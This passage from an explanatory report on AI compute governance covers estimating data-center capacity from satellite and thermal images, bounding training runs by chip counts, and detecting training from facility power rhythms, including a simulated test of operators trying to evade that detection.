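This match supports the estimate of cooling capacity, but not necessarily an estimate of IT power. With a cooling overhead of 1.2, a capacity of 210.5 MW would suggest about 175 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's current figure for each completed building at the Omaha site is 79 MW. Presumably much of the cooling capacity is spare, or Epoch AI gave more weight to other evidence. An analyst with only the image and the formula would probably have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of two.

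Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it describes its estimates for both as near-perfect. In other cases it compares the model's result with a less direct reference, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips. The results were between 77 and 118 percent of these reference values. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model partly to fit the same data, so the model would probably be somewhat less accurate at a new site.

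Analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW. Product specifications suggest that an estimate of cooling capacity could be wrong by as much as a factor of two, because the same unit removes different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

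Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW. It noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water. The same mistake at a site with fewer units could produce a plausible figure that nobody would have an obvious reason to question.

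Colossus 1 in Memphis is a difficult case because it has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's calculations for the site range from about 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published capacity of 300 MW. The range would also have fit a capacity of 200 or 450 MW, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the model is accurate.

### Cross-checking at Stargate Abilene

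Epoch AI tries to find several sources for each site because each source has different weaknesses. At Stargate Abilene, it had six sources for the total power of each building. Some gave the power directly, and Epoch AI estimated it from the others using its models of cooling equipment and chips.

The chip model multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment. Epoch AI considers it more trustworthy than the cooling model, but developers rarely publish chip counts. At Abilene, the six estimates of total facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent.

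The highest estimate is 37 percent above the lowest, which is fairly close for such different methods. But for a campus of eight such buildings, the range would be about 1,110 to 1,520 MW, a difference as large as the power use of several ordinary data centers. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the estimates share a source. Crusoe, the site's developer, published both a power capacity and a chip count in its 2024 impact report, so estimates based on those two figures wouldn't be fully independent.

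Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who wrote *Compute at Scale*, were skeptical in late 2024 about using satellite images to track the spread of computing power. They argued, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, that the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption are all hard to determine from an image. The federation accepts that images can't show chips, but argues that the images can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

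Epoch AI's results support the federation on capacity, at least where the cooling equipment is visible and other documents exist. Heim and Pilz are still right about consumption, because counting fans shows how much heat a site could remove, not how much it is removing. They are also right about chips, because when Epoch AI has no direct information, it infers the chip type from the site's opening date and estimates of which chips the owner had bought. The federation's study isn't an independent test of Epoch AI's method, since its author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI.

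### Thermal images

Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight, so a data center that is switched off looks much like one that is running. SatVu's *High res, high confidence, real world thermal intelligence* describes how analysts have used indirect signs of activity, such as smoke, melted snow on a roof or cars in the parking lot. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, which depends on their temperature and material. If the chillers and transformers are warmer than similar idle equipment nearby, they are probably in use.

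In December 2025, SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released one of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu says that heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the company probably took the image in 2023, before its first satellite, HotSat-1, failed that December. That would make the image about two years old when it was released.

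SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, and released images from it in May. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reports that, according to the company, one image showed the Jamnagar oil refinery in India operating at reduced capacity. The Federation of American Scientists expects the satellite's resolution to be sharp enough to show useful heat patterns at data centers, but leaves the question to future research.

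Drones can take much more detailed thermal images. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* describes a January 2026 survey of a data center campus in Red Oak, Texas. An industry database listed one 52 MW unit as under construction and due to start at the end of February, but SynMax found from the unit's heat that it was already running. The company charges $1,000 for a drone visit and analysis, and a single high-resolution satellite image often costs at least that much.

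A site in Vineland, New Jersey, shows why it matters whether installed equipment is running. DataOne is building the site, which the cloud company Nebius uses. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from the rooftop chillers that DataOne delivered the first 25 MW in about October 2025. They saw workers still installing the second batch in mid-December and put completion of the full 50 MW in January or February 2026. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, however, reports that a drone survey of a unit there found cooling equipment across the roof, all of it cold, and concludes that the unit had no power yet. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* identifies the site as the one Nebius uses.

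The two firms may have observed different buildings, or observed them on different dates. If they observed the same equipment at about the same time, the thermal survey is better evidence of whether it was running, since a company can install chillers months before using them. But a single survey can't show whether the equipment was running the week before. Both firms sell their data. Settling the question would require a reading from the site's electricity meter.

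Some evidence comes from researchers who don't sell thermal images, though most of it concerns other kinds of facility. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment in which Stanford analysts and students compared HotSat-1 images with ordinary satellite images and other public evidence. They concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating. This supports the claim that thermal satellites can detect activity, but a reactor is a different source of heat from a data center.

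*Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector* (Friedland and Holloway, 2025) explored free thermal data from the American Landsat 8 satellite for one data center site in Atlanta. It left changes in heat over time at several data centers for future work. Landsat's thermal sensor has a resolution of about 100 meters, so a single pixel can cover a whole building, its parking lot and part of the road, and the data can't show which chillers are on.

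No independent study appears to have compared thermal satellite images of AI data centers with their measured power use. Such a test would need images of several sites at different loads and in different seasons, because a roof can be hot in summer even when the computers below are idle. Vaughan explains in *Thermal Infrared Remote Sensing at Yellowstone 201* that US Geological Survey scientists have to consider the season, the time of day and the type of ground when they interpret thermal images of the park. Analysts of data centers have to make the same allowances for roofs and asphalt.

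Even a well-tested thermal image would be a poor measure of a site's power use, because the camera records surface temperatures rather than how much heat leaves the site. A cooling tower gets rid of most of its heat by evaporating water, so it can remove many megawatts of heat without becoming very hot. The image also doesn't show what kind of computing is being done. The Rockdale site is a Bitcoin mine, and its warm chillers and transformers would look much the same if the chips inside were training a model.

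### The outward appearance of reactors and laboratories

Large power reactors are easier to recognize than data centers. Most have a domed or cylindrical containment building next to a long turbine hall. The plant releases its waste heat through large cooling towers or channels to a river or the sea. Coal plants can have the same cooling towers, so analysts look for the whole arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists has labeled such features in satellite images of the CFR-600, a Chinese reactor.

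A government can still disguise a smaller reactor. Syria built one near the Euphrates at Al Kibar, which Israel bombed in September 2007. According to American officials, the Syrians had added walls and a false roof to hide an outline that resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The reactor drew cooling water from the river through pipes and had no cooling tower. It was built to make plutonium rather than electricity, so it also lacked a turbine hall and large power lines. American officials identified it partly from photographs taken on the ground and inside the building.

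In SPIE's *Satellite warriors*, Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear analyst who has used satellite data to study North Korea's weapons program, says that most of this work depends on inference. Analysts look for patterns and departures from them. They can learn more from activity at a known reactor than at a data center because the reactor's purpose is narrower.

A BSL-4 laboratory has no distinctive outline. The sealed rooms and airlocks are inside, as is the equipment for treating waste, which is often on separate floors above and below the laboratory. An image may show exhaust stacks on the roof, backup generators and a security fence, but hospitals and drug factories can have those too. Boston University's laboratory is a seven-story building on an urban medical campus. An analyst who didn't already know its purpose would have little reason to pick it out from the research buildings around it, and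 couldn't tell from above whether it was BSL-3 or BSL-4.

Iraq's biological weapons program shows that a plausible civilian explanation can help conceal a weapons facility for years. Iraq told United Nations inspectors in 1991 that its Al Hakam plant made animal feed. The plant's fermenters could make either feed or biological agents, and Iraq admitted only in 1995 that it had used them to make anthrax and botulinum toxin. Inspectors had been inside the plant before that admission, so a satellite image of the roof would have been very unlikely to reveal what the plant made.

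Large AI data centers are much easier to see from above than laboratories because they need so much power and cooling, but their purpose is about as hard to judge. An analyst can infer from an image that a building is a data center with roughly 100 MW of cooling, but could infer less about a laboratory's capacity from its exhaust stacks.

### Clouds, cost, legal limits and hidden cooling

Clouds block both ordinary and thermal cameras. Sentinel-2 passes over most places about every five days, but in a rainy region several images in a row may be useless. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) shows how to follow an Amazon site with free images, using a 30-day window to find clear ones. A month's delay matters little for tracking construction.

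Researchers have used the same free images to date construction at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site, because sharp images were infrequent. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) uses software to search 335 Sentinel-2 observations from December 2019 to July 2024, about one every five days, for changes in small groups of pixels. A change in how the satellite's data were recorded caused a jump across the whole area in January 2022, and the researchers had to correct for it before they could date any construction.

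Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night because they send out their own signal and record what comes back. Radar shows the shape of buildings and large equipment, so it could help monitor construction in cloudy regions, but it doesn't measure heat. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the methods that researchers have yet to assess for tracking data centers.

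High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and the federation reports that a recent image of a site can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 an image, photographing 100 sites monthly would cost $1.2 million a year, and photographing them daily would cost $36.5 million. A government could afford either, but a small research group would have to choose its sites carefully. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes daily coverage of many sites as extremely expensive. It presents a way to generate artificial images of imaginary facilities, so that researchers can test how often inspectors would need to look, and at what resolution, without buying real images.

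Governments can also restrict what companies sell. The US Commerce Department licenses private American imaging satellites and can order operators to limit their images for national security or foreign policy reasons. A 1996 law bars American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign sellers. The limit was two meters until 2020, when the government lowered it to 40 centimeters. At two-meter resolution, an analyst could follow a data center's construction but couldn't count the fans on a chiller.

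A government can achieve a similar result by buying exclusive rights to images, as the United States did in October 2001 for images of Afghanistan from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. Outside researchers who monitor an AI agreement could therefore lose their images during a crisis, when they would need them most. Countries with their own spy satellites would not have this problem. Drones are more vulnerable to local restrictions because someone has to fly them near the site. The surveys in Texas and New Jersey would be much harder to repeat in a country that didn't want them.

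Some data centers show no obvious cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design has no visible fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI can't apply its cooling model to these buildings, but it expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Google's data center in Hamina, Finland, uses seawater for cooling, so it needs no large field of fans.

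Analysts can still recognize Amazon's buildings by their shape, as Epoch AI did in Mississippi, and estimate their power from generator permits or utility records. These methods work because Amazon repeats its designs and builds mostly where officials publish documents. A developer trying to defeat the cooling model could use an unfamiliar building design, bring in cold water through buried pipes and connect to an existing power plant. The project would cost more and take longer, but analysts could learn very little about the data center's capacity from an image of the finished roof.

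## What a site's capacity says about a training run

An observer who has estimated a data center's power can use a short calculation to find an upper limit on the training the site could do. But each step depends on an assumption, and some of the assumptions can change the limit by a factor of two or more.

### From megawatts to FLOP

The observer first estimates how many chips the site can hold by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and the network. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists 1,453 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a chip in a GB200 server, from NVIDIA's next generation. The newer chip has the peak speed of 2.53 H100s. A site with 100 MW of IT power could hold about 69,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) if filled with H100s, or about 121,000 if filled with the newer chips.

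When Epoch AI has to infer the chip type from a site's opening date, it assumes that chips enter service about three months after they are sold, so it expects a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 to contain NVIDIA's B200. If the power estimate could also be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the 100 MW site might hold between 49,000 and 169,000 H100 equivalents.

The second step is from chips to the size of a run:

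training FLOP ≤ H100e × 1.979 × 10^15 per second × utilization × seconds

The large number is the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so a run in 16-bit numbers would do half as much computation in the same time. Utilization is the share of the peak speed that goes into training the model. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes an average of 40 percent.

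Since 40 percent is a typical value, an unusually efficient developer could exceed a limit based on it. To set a limit that no developer could exceed, a regulator would have to assume 100 percent, which makes the result 2.5 times higher. Even that limit would be too low if a developer managed to train in 4-bit numbers, which the newest chips process even faster.

### Two worked cases

Epoch AI's current figure for Amazon's New Carlisle site is 818,000 H100 equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, the site would perform about 6.5 × 10^20 operations per second. It would pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 4.3 hours, and could reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

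The second case is a site of 10,000 H100e, which needs about 10 MW by the usual rule of thumb, or 8 to 15 MW depending on the chips. It would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days. The table also includes Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI now ranks first by computing speed.

| Site | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Most it could do in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 15 days | 146 days | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
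| New Carlisle, 818,000 H100e | 4.3 hours | 43 hours | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Colossus 2, 1,112,000 H100e | 3.2 hours | 32 hours | 7 × 10^27 FLOP |

A regulator can use these figures to rule out some training runs. The small site would need four years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, so it can't have done one alone. But the figures don't show that any run took place. New Carlisle would have the same capacity if it had been used to answer customers' questions for the 90 days.

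A regulator can also use the formula in reverse to decide which sites to watch. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days needs about 162,000 H100e, so a regulator enforcing a ban at that level might ignore smaller sites. However, a developer willing to train for a year would need only about 40,000 H100e.

Few developers would want to wait that long. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also finds that runs of more than about nine months are probably a poor investment, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who started later could overtake one who started early. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as a soft maximum. These arguments are commercial, and a developer trying to stay under a regulator's size limit might accept a slower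 run.

A site can also grow during a run. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100e in December 2025 and 690,000 in late March 2026. Using today's figure of 818,000 for a run from that winter would overstate how much computing the site could have done, so the regulator needs a record of its capacity over time.

### How much of a site the largest runs use

Pilz and colleagues compared the largest company-owned AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025 with the largest known training runs. They estimated the speed each run needed by dividing its total FLOP by its duration and allowing for 40 percent utilization. The largest machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest runs required.

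Each run may have used all of a smaller machine rather than a tenth of the largest one. The data also cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest runs. Still, a tenfold gap that lasted six years is good evidence that the limit for the largest site is usually far above any run actually taking place.

More recent figures show a similar gap. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. New Carlisle could match that in about nine days and do ten times as much in 90. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because developers have published little about the size of their runs since early 2025, and some have probably done larger ones.

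A large site may also hold many runs at once. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A capacity estimate is equally consistent with 23 such runs, one much larger run, or none.

### Experiments, customers and unreleased models

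Developers divide their chips among several uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI uses press reports to put Anthropic's computing costs that year at about $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference.

Only a small part of the research share goes to the final training of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent 9.6 percent of it this way in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. One reason, according to Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that developers want to be sure a method works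 before they commit to a long and expensive run.

Denain and Wu had only three companies to study. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs took 22.6 percent of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12 percent if that model's family is excluded.

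If OpenAI's 2024 share also held in 2025, final runs would have taken about 5 percent of all its computing. Their share of operations was probably higher, because the estimate measures spending, and chips used for experiments spend more time idle. Epoch AI has elsewhere attributed about a third of AI's power demand to training, a third to experiments and a third to inference. Denain and Wu's estimate is better founded for the companies it covers, because it starts from their spending, but it counts only final runs of released models. It classes a large model that a company trained but kept to itself as other research, although a regulator would care about that model too.

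These are company-wide averages, and a company doesn't have to use every site the same way. It could use all of one campus for a single training run for three months and serve customers from the others. A regulator therefore can't estimate the size of a run at a site by multiplying the site's limit by 5 percent.

### Who is using the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes an entire site changing users without new construction. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for its own models, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's records show about 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 in both November 2025 and May 2026.

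Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. The limit of about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days applies to the three together. If one of them had half the chips, its own limit would be half as high, but outsiders don't know how the chips are divided. For some sites, outsiders don't even know who the users are. Epoch AI's records list no user for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, the fifth-largest known site by IT power.

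A site's user may also not want to train very large models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Meta, for example, uses many of its AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. A site full of such chips has the same theoretical limit as one that an AI developer rents.

For these reasons, a regulator may get a more useful limit on the size of a training run by adding all the chips available to one developer. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips could perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. This limit would hold wherever OpenAI trained, but it depends on the company's own disclosure.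 No other leading developer has published its power capacity year by year.

### Training after the first stage

The formula treats a training run as one job with a beginning and an end, but Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes several kinds of work. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. They then fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores. They may also use existing models to write new training data. Microsoft built its Fairwater sites so that it can move chips among these tasks as needed.

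Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because much of it consists of generating answers. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining on the Chinese companies' chips. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20 percent in one part of their article and 1 to 10 percent in another, which suggests the figure is uncertain. At 10 percent, New Carlisle could do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days instead of 5 × 10^27.

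A model's later training can also happen months after pretraining and at another site. In that case, the most computation one building could do in 90 days would be too low a limit for the whole model. A regulator applying a threshold to the total would have to add up the stages, and would need the developer's records to know which computations belonged to which model.

### Runs across linked campuses

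The limit that one site's capacity sets on a training run is also too low when a developer trains a model at several sites at once, as some already do. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster of chips. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fiber-optic network that joins two Fairwater campuses so they can work on the same training job. In it, Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, says the largest models need "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that."

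The usual way to split a training run across sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a copy of the model, processes part of each batch of training data, and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then combine their results before any of them starts the next batch. If this exchange is slow, the chips sit idle, so the link between sites has to be very fast.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The run would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. The sites would take about five seconds to process each batch and less than a quarter of a second to exchange results, so the network would add at most five days to the run. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than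 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

The calculation shows that distance isn't a serious technical barrier. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run and more reliable, and to link sites when they can't get enough power in one place.

The link between the two Fairwater campuses makes a large difference to the limit on a training run. Atlanta has 769,000 H100e and alone could do about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI's records show another 450,000 H100e in Wisconsin in May 2026. If both campuses worked on one model, the limit would rise to about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

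A regulator has to know about the link to make this calculation. Microsoft announced its network, but another company might not. Microsoft also reused some cables it had acquired years earlier, so the absence of new fiber trenches doesn't rule out a link. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because sites that only generate answers need much less communication with one another than sites that share pretraining. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* concludes that governments should still be able to track who trains the most advanced models, but that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder.

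### More computing from the same power

A site's computing capacity can rise even if its power supply doesn't. Pilz and colleagues found that the peak speed per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, an owner who kept replacing a building's chips could double its computing speed in about two and a half years with the same power, grid connection and generator permits.

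A power threshold would therefore have to fall over time to keep matching the same size of training run. If 10 MW corresponded to the largest run that a law allowed without a licence, the same run would correspond to about 4 MW three years later.

H100 equivalents avoid this problem, but they are based on peak speed, which is an imperfect measure of the useful work a site can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity measured by peak speed grew 2.6 times. This result concerns inference, so it doesn't change the limit on training FLOP.

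### Construction as advance warning

Capacity may be more useful for forecasting. A large campus takes one to several years to build, so observers can anticipate a higher limit on training compute well before a developer can reach it.

A 90-day training run of 10^28 FLOP at a single site needs about 1.6 million H100 equivalents at 40 percent utilization, more than any known site has today. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that the Goodnight campus in Texas will be the first to have enough, with 2 million in October 2027. Governments that wanted to agree on a limit before such a run became possible would have most of a year to do so. Meta's Hyperion campus should follow with 3.7 million at the start of 2028, enough for about 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days.

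Linking campuses would shorten this period. Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin to reach 890,000 H100e in February 2027. Adding Atlanta's current chips brings the total to about 1.66 million H100e, so Microsoft could pass the same level eight months before Goodnight does.

The forecasts are imprecise. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt of facility power the following February, but its later records show that in April the site had only about half its present computing speed. A late site gives governments more time than they expected. Changes to past estimates are a bigger concern. One set of Epoch AI's records puts Meta's Prometheus site at 760,000 H100e in May 2026, but Prometheus is missing from the current top five, even though the fifth-largest site has only 637,000. Epoch AI has presumably lowered its estimate or changed what it counts as part of the site.

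The amount of warning also depends on whether the site needs a new building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for building the shell in most American markets and an average wait of four years for power. But xAI says it got Colossus 1 running in 122 days, a figure the investment firm BOND repeats. The company moved into an empty appliance factory, so it had no shell to build, and it used gas turbines while it waited for the grid.

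Developers who rent chips in existing data centers give no such warning. Epoch AI estimates that a company spending up to about $30 million can rent chips with almost no delay, while a data center costing $3 billion takes one to two years. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold, needs about 3.5 million hours of H100 time at 40 percent utilization. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the range Denain and Wu assume, that costs between $5 million and $11 million. Watching construction can therefore warn a regulator of runs too large for today's sites, but a developer could pass the threshold next month in an existing data center.

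## Telling training from other work by its power draw

A site's capacity is the same whatever its chips are doing, so a regulator trying to detect training needs a signal that changes with the work. During large training runs, power draw rises and falls about once a second as thousands of chips compute and then wait for one another. A fast meter outside the operator's control might record this pattern, but researchers have so far tested the idea for whole facilities only on simulated power data, and equipment that protects the grid can weaken the signal.

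### Why training has a rhythm

During training, chips at one site or across linked campuses compute separately, then exchange their results before any of them starts the next batch of data. Each cycle is called a step. A chip can draw close to its maximum power while computing and close to its idle power during the exchange, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

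For an H100, the drop can be 80 percent within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI training. Because the chips pause together, their drops add up to tens of megawatts at a large site. The percentage drop for a whole run is smaller, presumably in part because other equipment keeps drawing power. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume an average of 30 percent, based on earlier measurements. At that average, a run that drew 100 MW while computing would fall to about 70 MW during each exchange.

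How long a step takes depends on the model, the hardware and the amount of data in each batch. Ko and Zhu use a range of 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, or hertz (Hz), because reports on grid disturbances had linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz.

Power draw during inference usually lacks a steady rhythm. A company runs many copies of a model, each answering its own requests. The serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. The copies also don't wait for one another, so some draw more power while others draw less. When 10,000 servers rise and fall together, as in training, their combined swing is 10,000 times that of one server. When they fluctuate independently, it is about 100 times, because the combined swing then grows with the square root of the number of servers.

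*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems these sites cause, notes that coordinated inference can also produce rapid power swings across many machines.

### What a slow meter misses

A monthly electricity bill gives a single total, in which the rises and falls cancel out. A 15-minute reading has the same problem, since it averages about 900 cycles of a 1 Hz rhythm. For a cycle with frequency *f*, a meter that averages over *τ* seconds keeps this fraction of the swing:

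|sin(π*fτ*) ÷ (π*fτ*)|

When power draw swings at 1 Hz, averaging over half a second keeps about 64 percent of the swing, and averaging over a full second removes it. A 15-minute average keeps less than 0.04 percent. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that about 85 percent of commercial electricity meters in the United States are smart meters that record every 15 minutes or every hour. Their readings show how much power a site uses and can help in searches across the grid, but they can't show the rapid power swings of training.

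Grid operators already own faster instruments called phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current many times a second. Utilities have installed them widely to detect oscillations. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from the US national laboratory PNNL, finds that these units work very well for slow oscillations. The version published by NASPI, a North American group that promotes such measurements, gives the range as about 0.1 to 2 Hz, which includes the usual frequency of power swings during training. To attribute an oscillation to one data center, a regulator would still need an instrument at or near that site's grid connection.

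Reliability rules may make such instruments more common. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued an alert on large computing sites that also covers instrumentation, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). It was the third alert of its level in NERC's 58-year history. NERC (2026) lists AI training among the loads that concern it.

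### A test on simulated facility power

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham ask whether a regulator could detect training with a single meter for the whole facility. They had no recordings from such a meter, so they simulated some with Ko and Zhu's model of training. They also made the rhythm drift, as it does in real runs, because every step waits for the slowest chip. One overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours.

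The researchers simulated 400 five-minute recordings for each level of drift. In half of them, one large training run accounted for 90 percent of the peak computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs accounted for the rest. In the other half, the researchers replaced the large run with inference and kept the small jobs.

The simplest test, which checks the whole recording for one strong frequency, misses many runs when the rhythm drifts. It detected 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59 percent when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.1 Hz and 23 percent when it drifted by 0.4 Hz. The researchers therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that can follow a changing frequency.

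The software, called a tracker, divides the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. Within each frame, it compares the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz with the typical strength in that frame. It then finds the path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies without jumping far between them, and calculates a score:

score = (total strength along the path − penalty for jumps) ÷ number of frames

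A slowly drifting rhythm gets a high score because the path can follow it. Inference also has strong frequencies, but they are scattered, so a path connecting them has to make many jumps. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that only 1 percent of the recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

The tracker detected every training run when the drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and it detected 99 percent at 0.8 Hz and 96 percent at 1.5 Hz. The researchers compared it with a near-optimal test that used the exact average spectrum of each kind of recording, which no regulator would have. That test detected every run, so better software could add at most four percentage points under these conditions.

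The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33 percent with one reading a second, and to 32 percent when each reading was averaged over a full second, even at 20 readings a second. Two readings a second are enough only because a rhythm faster than 1 Hz then appears in the data as a slower one, which the tracker can still follow. Meters that filter out fast changes to prevent such false frequencies would need about 3.4 readings a second.

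The researchers also simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and tried to evade it. Most of their attempts failed. The most effective one escaped detection in 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but a large training run lasts weeks or months, so the researchers could combine recordings. This caught 44 percent of these runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Watching for longer would not have exposed most of the others.

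Evasion also required much more computation. In tests with a language model of 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, the two most effective forms needed 93 and 267 percent more to reach the same result. Within six hours, the simulated monitor caught every run that used the 267 percent form. With 93 percent more computation, a 90-day run would take about 174 days on the same chips. The extra computation needed for a large model could be quite different.

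At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a regulator would get about three false alarms a day from every site that followed the rules, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. The combined test is much stricter and raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, close to its target of 0.1 percent.

In theory, that rate stays low however long the regulator watches, as long as one false alarm doesn't make another more likely. At a real site, a harmless job with a regular cycle could run for weeks and cause an alarm in every recording. A regulator would have to set the threshold for each site using recordings from periods known to be free of large training runs.

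### Measurements at the chip

Other researchers have tested real chips, with meters much closer to the computation. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, sampling the probe's output 10 million times a second. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models and 25 other kinds of work, counting an idle chip as one.

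A chip working alone has no results to exchange with other chips, so it barely shows the rhythm that a facility meter would record. On a single NVIDIA A100, an older chip, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the rhythm changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. Gargiulo and Kulp relied mainly on a different feature, the update to the model's parameters at the end of each training step, which inference doesn't have. Memory speed limits this update, so the chip draws less power than during the rest of the step.

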